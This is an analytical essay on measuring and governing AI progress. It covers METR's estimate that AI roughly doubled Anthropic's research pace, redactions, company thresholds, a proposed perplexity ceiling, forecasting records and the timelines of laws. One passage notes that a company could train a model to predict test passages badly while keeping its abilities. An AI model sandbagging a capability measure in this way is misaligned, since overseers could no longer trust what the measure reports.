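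Anthropic's staff gave a far higher estimate for themselves. In informal Slack polls, where they voted with emoji, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Developers in its 2025 trial had misjudged even whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, and an earlier Anthropic survey of 16 people had produced estimates of the productivity gain ranging from 30% to 700%.

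A twelvefold gain, even if measured accurately, would be compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes half of the research process 12 times as fast and leaves the other half, such as waiting for training runs, unchanged. The whole process then takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its former time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. People can also spend the time they save on less valuable work. One researcher said the team used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tries far more of them, but presumably it had skipped the least promising ones first.

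METR looked for limits that could stop the acceleration in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of one that would take effect within 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in. Most of the help still came from AI assisting people. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" there.

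Outsiders would learn a lot from seeing the evidence on experiments. Whitfill and Wu could not tell whether researchers can substitute for computing power, partly because they had to guess how much of it companies use for research. METR saw detailed compute figures, but Anthropic removed the discussion of bottlenecks from the public version.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose any removals. METR states in the published version that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

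Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially valuable, and that publishing what drives the speed-up would show rivals how to go faster too, which would increase the risks that METR is worried about.

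This is a reasonable argument against publication, and it gets stronger as the findings get more serious, because if little had sped up, there would be no roadmap to protect. The public is therefore likely to see the least evidence when it needs it most. This was less of a problem in METR's earlier work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged the redactions justified on balance. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, it knew of no important redactions beyond those it had noted.

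Some information is missing for reasons other than secrecy. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The evaluators also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

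### Where companies draw the line

A measured speed-up has consequences only if a rule refers to it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress, whether observed or expected. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires a much larger speed-up for its highest threshold. A company would have to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The framework calls this a lagging indicator and gives an alternative criterion, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

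Requiring a sustained speed-up protects against false alarms but uses up warning time. Suppose a company's rule requires three months of progress at five times the old pace. By the time the company confirms the speed-up, its models have made 15 months of ordinary progress. If the time horizon ordinarily doubles every six months, it would double two and a half times, from 10 hours to about 57. In the opening hypothetical example, danger begins at 40 hours, so the rule would take effect after the models had passed that point, even though the burst began at the first usable sign.

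*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that differences like these make it hard for outsiders to verify that a threshold has been crossed, and put careful companies under pressure to match the weakest rule. Companies' thresholds differ for cyberattacks as well as for AI research. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm is expected, while OpenAI's depends on what a model can do, so the same model may cross one but not the other. Anthropic put off setting a cyber threshold, then dropped the category in February 2026.

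A proposed common minimum for AI research depends on the rate of progress. An auditor would choose a measure of progress, establish a baseline trend and test whether a new model breaks that trend. The choice of measure, baseline or test can determine the result.

The baseline matters because AI had probably already sped up once. Ho and colleagues put that bend in April 2024, when the slope of their index rose 1.95 times. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it lies after the bend. Taking models from all developers, METR found a further rise of 1.4 times, which is well short of a doubling. Measured against the slower trend before April 2024, the same progress is about 1.95 × 1.4, or 2.7 times as fast, and the line is far behind. (The two indices are not identical, so this is only approximate.)

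The choice of measure can matter even more. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental skill, the doubling time fell from 14 months to three, making progress 4.7 times as fast, just under OpenAI's factor of five. Progress in general capability became only about 1.4 times as fast across the same break, which would not meet Anthropic's factor of two.

Whether a company has crossed a threshold also depends on how much certainty is required. METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with a best estimate of 1.9. An auditor who requires the data to rule out anything below 2 would say Anthropic has not crossed the line. One who goes by the best estimate would say it is just short. One who assumes a crossing unless the data rule it out would say it has crossed. All three would be reading the data correctly, so a policy that names a factor without assigning the burden of proof lets the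 company choose which standard to apply.

### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

METR had already criticised how Anthropic judged this. The company's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. Because most available tests had become too easy for the model, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

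METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so 16 people who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same result as 16 who thought it impossible. Respondents also read in the questionnaire that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and the key table described the abilities in question as ones that "we don't expect to see".

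Five people nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never answered the question directly, but the company wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) objected to that statement in its original review, but later removed the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

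METR also criticised the threshold itself. A test for whether AI has fully replaced researchers would miss the case where people still choose the direction but AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results, which could speed up progress enormously. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but mostly for its own reasons. One was that nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research during months of public use. By the time METR published its review on 8 May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

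In August, Anthropic reported on the pace of research instead. According to the public version of its report, AI had sped up research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Brinsa describes a private version that was less certain. Its central estimate was a speedup of just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2x plausible. Using data from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

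*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but that they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi, went further and interpreted her colleagues' findings and Anthropic's policy to mean that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

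On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

Of the two grounds the policy allows, only expectation can give warning before the threshold is crossed. METR dated the acceleration to October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later, so outside confirmation came after the company had made progress that would have taken more than two years at the old pace. Proof would have taken even longer, since the difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the range from 1.1 to 2.9. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic had removed its forecasts from METR's report. The declaration doesn't settle METR and Anthropic's disagreement over whether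 the July models had crossed the threshold.

### Limiting AI by perplexity

Thresholds for research speed can signal when a company should be more careful, but they do not limit how capable a model may be. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on capability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes a series of ceilings on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company could pass each ceiling only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, and the ceilings would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

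Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For two pieces with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, the same as for a model that gives four possible pieces equal probability each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

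Perplexity is attractive as a policy measure because an auditor could calculate it quickly from text the company has never seen, without human graders or invented tasks. It also changes gradually and, unlike a benchmark score, doesn't reach a maximum. It would still need a common standard, because models divide text into pieces differently. If one model has a perplexity of 4 on a text it divides into 100 pieces, a second model that gives the whole text the same probability but divides it into 50 larger pieces has a perplexity of 16. Calculating perplexity per character would solve this problem.

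Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

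The last objection is probably the most serious. Developers lower perplexity mainly in pretraining. Reinforcement learning afterwards can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. The reasoning models of 2024 gained much of their ability this way. A company that reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by moving computing power to reinforcement learning. It could even train a model to predict test passages badly while keeping its other abilities.

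Perplexity could still be useful alongside other measures. A sudden improvement in perplexity would be evidence of better pretraining, which benchmarks can't easily separate from later training. A binding limit would also have to cover what models learn after pretraining. Measuring that would require benchmarks, with the same flaws that made perplexity attractive as an alternative.

### What independent evaluators would need to see

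METR's work at Anthropic shows which records matter most. An evaluator needs the scores of unreleased models and the dates when employees began using them, because launches come later. After the February report, METR also recommended tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on each research input, because these may change before benchmark scores do. Records of how computing power is divided among experiments, final training runs and safety work would help show whether chips are the bottleneck. To separate AI's contribution from that of new staff, evaluators would need trials that randomly choose which teams get the newest model or more computing power. Surveys can't replace these trials while people misjudge their own speed as badly as the developers did in 2025.

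METR's estimates of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers could mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead or that its earlier scores were misleading. Determining which would require the same records from several companies.

Someone other than METR would also have to see the evidence. McCandlish objects to publishing the details, but a regulator or a second team of evaluators could see them in confidence and confirm or dispute the conclusion without revealing them to rivals. Thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the full report. METR reviewed the February report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication entirely. Anthropic did not use the veto, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish cannot promise to report unfavorable findings.

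Finally, the access would have to be permanent. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment, and Anthropic finished training at least two new models in that time.

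## Indicators and forecasts, and how they have performed

Few governments can send evaluators into an AI company for eleven weeks, let alone keep them there. Most have to rely on public indicators (measurements that should change as a threshold gets closer) and on forecasts by people who follow the field. Some of those forecasts are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### What makes an indicator useful

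An indicator has to change early enough to leave time for a response. Economic growth is a poor choice because it would rise only after businesses had put very capable AI to work. An indicator also has to be hard to game, since the companies that might face restrictions because of it are the ones that train the models. And someone has to set the cut-off in advance, or people who dislike a result can argue that the cut-off should be slightly higher.

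Even an indicator that meets these conditions is useless if it would look the same with the threshold decades away. Suppose officials see a 20% chance that a threshold is less than three years off. A certain sign appears in 80% of cases where the threshold is that close and in 20% of cases where it isn't. If the sign appears, the chance rises to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If the sign would also appear in 60% of cases where the threshold is further off, the chance that it is near rises only to 25%. Models have been setting benchmark records for years, so a new record is weak evidence that the threshold is near.

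The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, applied this idea to AI between May 2022 and October 2023. It rated near-term questions by their value of information, or how much the answer would change a forecast of the eventual outcome. A question rates low if everyone already knows the answer or if no answer would change anyone's forecast.

### Choosing canaries

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone suggested a systematic way to choose indicators, by looking for milestones that many later ones depend on. They called these indicators canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn of bad air.

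To identify milestones, Cremer and Whittlestone interviewed 25 experts, most of them in machine learning and computer science but some in fields such as neuroscience and animal cognition. They asked what deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, could not do, rather than asking for a path to human-level AI, which nobody has the training to predict. They turned each limitation into a milestone, producing a list of 34 that included grammar, causal reasoning and common sense.

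The experts then meet to map how the milestones depend on each other. For example, an arrow from grammar to reading comprehension would mean that progress in grammar makes progress in reading more likely. The canaries are the milestones with the most outgoing arrows. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) also counts bottlenecks as canaries. A bottleneck is the only route to an important later milestone.

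Their worked example was AI that performs as well as an average adult on the mental abilities that paid work requires. They drew the map for this example themselves, without the experts, and presented it only as an illustration. In 2020 they used it to identify two canaries. The first was symbol-like representation, the ability to break down what a system perceives into separate concepts that it can recombine. They expected grammar and mathematical reasoning to follow from this. The second was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge in a form that the system can retrieve and revise. They expected this to allow continuous learning, and planning in settings where rewards come long after actions. In 2021 they added reasoning about things that a scene doesn't show, such as people's intentions.

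The 2021 paper also sketches how its method could be applied to a narrower problem, the manipulation of voters. Researchers would ask people who run online influence campaigns what holds them back. A likely answer is that voters stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language experts would then map the skills a convincing bot needs. The canary might be sentiment analysis, which means recognising the feelings expressed in a text, and regulators could monitor research on it.

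### What became of the canaries

Language models have reached many of the later milestones on the map. They write grammatical text, answer questions about long documents and pictures, and prove research-level theorems. But nobody can say when symbol-like representation arrived, because that milestone had no test or cut-off, and researchers still disagree about whether the representations inside language models are symbol-like. A regulator relying on it as an early warning would have seen its consequences before being able to tell that it had arrived.

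Flexible memory is a more complicated case. AI agents now work for hours in changing environments, an ability the map placed after flexible memory. They do this mostly by keeping notes and rereading long records, while the model usually stays fixed between training runs. If note-keeping counts as flexible memory, the canary appeared at the same time as the abilities it was meant to precede. If it doesn't, developers produced those abilities without flexible memory. A milestone with an alternative route is by definition not a bottleneck, but nobody could have listed all the routes in 2020.

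As for voters, bots became fluent because developers trained ever larger models on general text, not because of research into sentiment analysis, so someone monitoring that research would have been watching the wrong field.

Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method assumes a delay between a canary and the milestones that depend on it. General training on large amounts of text shortened this delay by improving many abilities at once. But two people drew this map as a demonstration, so its failure is weak evidence about what a large and varied group would produce. Cremer and Whittlestone also expected narrower questions to give more reliable maps. A map of the steps in AI research that still need people would be narrower, and each step could have a test. However, developers could also use a good map to choose what to work on next, a risk that Cremer and Whittlestone recognised.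 Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions.

### What experts, staff and the public expect

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly gathers forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also includes members of the public and superforecasters (people who have predicted world events unusually well in tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports answers collected between 20 April and 11 May.

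One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other questions were about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The table gives the median answers.

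| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not given |

The 2050 date in the last row is when the median expert saw a 50% chance of AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so someone who gave exactly these answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80%, or 40%. On the same assumption, the expert medians were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. With those figures, the overall chance would reach 50% only around 2057.

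*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of Anthropic with the American public. In August, 91% of the employees and 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it for them. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 of its own staff.

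Sacher and colleagues left out the public's "don't know" answers, which made up 12% to 21% of responses depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, Morning Consult repeated the question in September with 7,613 adults, and the share had risen to 44%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a five-point rise with samples this large, so either opinion changed within weeks or the panel attracted different people.

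The two groups differed much less about the present. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study. About 90% of staff and 38% of the public thought it could do so in 2027. Staff see unreleased models and how fast they arrive, which is a good reason to take their view of the trend seriously, but they also work for a company whose value depends on such expectations. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* reports that the median staff forecast was that AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new model by the end of 2030.

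### How definitions move the dates

Nearly all of Anthropic's staff expect Nobel-level AI by 2030, while the median expert on the panel puts AGI at 2050. The two groups are forecasting different things, so one person could consistently give both answers. A system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be worse than a good lawyer at running a trial. The word "every" makes the panel's definition especially demanding. If AI had a 95% chance of mastering each of 20 occupations by some date, and these chances were independent, the chance that it had mastered all 20 would be 0.95^20, or 36%. They are not fully independent, so the real figure would be higher, but still below 95%.

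The forecast date for AI completing tasks of a given length also depends on the success rate required. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, a difference of about 2.4 doublings. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the forecast date eight or nine months later.

Some forecasters define their threshold by what a company would do. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, predicts when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition measures usefulness well, but no company will ever put this choice to the test, so people could argue for years about whether the threshold has been reached.

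Respondents can also misunderstand what they are predicting. An early panel survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and did not let respondents reject all three. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that many people had probably misread the question. The question asked which scenario the panel would later judge to have happened, so that the organisers could score the answers, but respondents may have given the probability of each scenario instead. The organisers corrected their description of the results and maintained that the main findings stood. The AGI question similarly asks when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 followed by five years of argument should answer 2045.

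### Forecasts that were too slow

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted the best AI scores by June 2025 on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that they had underestimated progress. Experts in the field had assigned probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that models reached, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. Better language models raise all three scores together, so the results are closer to one surprise than to three, and multiplying the experts' probabilities, which gives 2%, would understate the chance of all three.

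The institute reported a larger forecasting error in biosecurity. Most experts in a 2025 study did not expect AI to cross one critical threshold until 2030, but it had already done so by early 2025.

Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon had almost reached the panel's forecast for the end of 2026. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implied a doubling time of about seven months, the pace METR had found in its 2025 paper. By the time the survey opened, METR had also estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, which would have brought the horizon to about 11 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. This exceeded the public's median forecast for December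 and was within half an hour of the other two medians. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months from there, it would reach eight hours in early 2027, so the experts' date of 2030 requires a marked slowdown.

### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, but hospitals still train them ten years later.

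The forecasts here that overestimated progress were about whole occupations or all human work, while those that underestimated it were mostly about test scores a few years ahead. This pattern makes sense, since a job includes tasks that no benchmark covers, and hospitals also need to settle who is liable for mistakes. But people remember spectacular failures better than ordinary ones, so we can't tell from a handful of famous predictions how often forecasters err in each direction.

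Ajeya Cotra's predictions for 2026 are easier to score because she gave numbers. On 14 January she predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was about five hours. In February, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her forecast much too conservative. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, she raised it to more than 100 hours.

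So far the January forecast looks better. METR's November measurements reached 27 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach about 35 hours by the end of December and 100 hours in mid-2027. The comparison is imperfect because METR's newer tasks are harder than those Cotra had in mind, and she doubted that anyone would be able to measure such long horizons by December.

Cotra based her view on more than the 12-hour estimate, whose range she knew was enormous. Opus 4.6 had also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. And she suspected that long projects consist mostly of shorter pieces. A team can easily split up a month of work, while a one-hour bug fix is hard to divide. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, AI systems acting as managers might therefore be able to run projects of any size. The measured time horizon could then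 jump from weeks to years with only a small gain in ability, which would make it a much worse indicator. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, since even dividing up a project requires understanding the whole.

### Forecasts of faster AI research

In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how much AI research would accelerate. This was more than a year before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They asked for predictions conditional on several hypothetical results. This approach helps identify indicators, because a test result that would greatly change someone's forecast is worth watching for. But nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true, and 18 people are too few to represent the field.

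In METR's spring 2026 survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. They predicted 2.5 for March 2027, which would be a 25% rise in a year, compared with the 54% rise they reported for the year before. METR's own employees gave lower answers than any other group it examined, perhaps because they knew how badly people judge their own productivity.

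Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without people by the end of 2026. Given what METR found at Anthropic in October, this will almost certainly not happen. That doesn't make 10% a bad forecast, because events with a 10% chance should not happen nine times out of ten.

### Asking groups

Averaging many forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel out. If each of n forecasters has an error of typical size s, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the typical error of their average is

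s × √(c + (1 − c)/n)

If the errors of 100 forecasters are uncorrelated, the error of their average forecast is a tenth as large as an individual's. If the correlation is 0.5, it is 71% as large, and adding another thousand people would hardly change it. Forecasters of AI read the same papers and look at the same graphs, so their errors are probably correlated. That would explain why the experts, superforecasters and public all gave such similar answers about the end of 2026, and why all three were so low.

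There is good evidence that some people forecast better than others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research in which superforecasters kept their lead over several years. But that research used questions about geopolitics, and superforecasters did worse than AI experts on the AI benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament. They have since changed their minds faster than the experts. Between 2025 and 2026, superforecasters' average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is an 8, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

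AI systems could provide cheap forecasts every day. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compares them with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. One reader called this unfair because the human side benefited from combining forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes four quarterly contests in which professional forecasters outscored AI systems every time, though one of the gaps could have been due to chance. Studies that find AI equal to the best human forecasters often use questions whose answers were already known, and the models may have been exposed to those answers.

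### Forecasts as triggers

Suppose a government needs 30 months to put a measure in place, so it starts work when a threshold is expected in 30 months. In the biosecurity case, a government that relied on the expected date of 2030 would have started in mid-2027. The threshold was crossed in early 2025, so the measure would have taken effect about five years late.

Expected dates for AGI also move back and forth. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks well-known forecasters, who brought their dates forward in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, all but one of those who changed their dates pushed them back. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date brought it forward again. A law tied to these dates could have lapsed in 2025 and come back into force a few months later.

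It would be better to act on the probability that the threshold will be crossed before a response could be ready. A measure that costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss is worth starting once that probability exceeds 5%, even if the most likely date is decades away. Cotra thought full automation in 2026 unlikely, but her 10% would have been enough. However, small probabilities are hard to check. It takes roughly a hundred comparable forecasts to distinguish a forecaster whose "5%" events happen 5% of the time from one whose "5%" events happen 10% of the time, and there are not that many comparable AI thresholds.

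Officials would also have to decide whose forecasts to use. Company staff have the best information, but if predicting rapid progress led to restrictions on their employer, they would have a reason to predict slower progress. Outside panels have less at stake, but the panel's 2026 survey shows how quickly their forecasts can go out of date. Such forecasts are good enough to justify cheap preparations, such as hiring inspectors or drafting a rule, because little is lost if progress comes later than predicted. To justify an expensive restriction, a government would also want a measured indicator with a cut-off set in advance.

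## How fast governance responds

In the invented cases so far, governments have had 30 months to respond to a warning. Real responses to AI have taken from four months to more than five years, depending largely on whether officials had the powers they needed when the problem appeared.

Officials respond in five stages: they recognise a problem, draft a measure, adopt it, wait for it to apply, and enforce it. A measure may legally apply to companies for a year or more before any regulator can punish them for ignoring it.

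### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Union's AI Act was the first comprehensive law on AI, and its stages are easy to date. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* begins in October 2020, when EU leaders asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to define high-risk AI objectively. The table adds dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and counts months from the Commission's proposal.

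| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| EU leaders ask for a definition of high-risk AI | October 2020 | −6 |
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 |
| EU governments agree on their version | December 2022 | 20 |
| Governments and Parliament reach a deal | December 2023 | 32 |
| Final vote | May 2024 | 37 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| First bans apply | February 2025 | 45 |
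| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| Enforcement of those duties begins | August 2026 | 63 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 79 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside other products apply | August 2028 | 87 |

It took 63 months before anyone could enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents. Drafting and negotiation took 37 of those months. The other 26 came after the final vote, and legislators chose most of that delay. *Early application of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) explains that the duties on these models applied a year before most of the Act because the technology was moving so fast. But the power to enforce them came a year after the duties. In the meantime, the European Commission's AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to the Commission's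 *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The high-risk rules, which cover uses such as sorting job applications and assessing loans, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them (Euronews, 2025). One reason, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. The EU passed the amendment in about eight months. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

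The EU's first duties on general-purpose models applied about 51 months after the law was proposed. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, the pace METR found in 2025, it doubles seven times in that period, growing from one minute to about two hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest pace, it doubles 14 times and grows from one minute to 273 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The slower pace is closer to what happened while the EU was legislating. The faster pace would apply to an equally slow law begun today if the trend held for four more years, which is not guaranteed. The doublings also may not be equal steps in capability.

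The 51-month count starts and ends too early to measure the response time for these models accurately. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act* lists the models among the additions that governments made in their version of December 2022, agreed six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The count also ends when the duties took effect, before anyone could enforce them. From December 2022 to August 2026, when the duties become enforceable, is 44 months, or six doublings at the slower pace and 12 at the faster one.

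### Quick measures and stalled ones

Some governments have acted much faster. The next table uses whatever event set each response going, so its figures are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Order to OpenAI, March 2023 | 4 |
| China's rules on generative AI | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Rules apply, August 2023 | 9 |
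| EU ban on AI-made sexual deepfakes | Grok investigation, January 2026 | Ban applies, December 2026 | 10 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Launch, November 2023 | 11 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | Law applies, January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | Law applies, January 2027 | 22 |
| US FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's warning about Mythos, April 2026 | No vote by early December | 8 so far |

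Italy's data-protection authority used existing law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data four months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT stayed offline in Italy for about four weeks, until OpenAI had added an age check and clearer privacy information. The authority could act this quickly because legislators had already written the rules it applied, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had taken more than six years to get from proposal to application.

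China's internet regulator published draft rules in April 2023 and had the final version in force by August, without needing a legislative vote. The rules cover only services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a model that a company develops and uses internally.

The UK government could set up its institute quickly because it needed only money and staff, and the United States announced a similar body the same month. Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. These institutes can shorten the recognition stage, as the UK institute tried to do with its November letter to the prime minister, but others have to carry out the remaining stages.

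California's law requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The table's figure of 12 months understates how long the state took to act, because the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction gives 23 months.

The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes shows how legislators can use a law already under discussion to respond to a new problem. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that in January the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X after sexual deepfakes made with its Grok tool appeared there. Legislators were already working on the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, so they added the ban to it.

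The US Congress has been slow at a different stage. Satariano and Kang covered this for The New York Times in September 2026, in *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*. According to the longer version in The Indian Express, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, read in April that Anthropic considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. That day she walked across the House floor to tell Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and the two quickly drafted a bill requiring safety testing.

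Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered Obernolte and Trahan's draft on 4 June, and they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Recognition had taken a day and drafting less than two months, but the bill then stalled. Some members wanted to wait until after November's elections, while others did not want to restrict an industry that Trump wanted to leave free. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte.

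The elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress from January, but Trump can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Legislators have not agreed on the main ideas, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Proposals range from incident reporting to a permanent ban on superintelligence.

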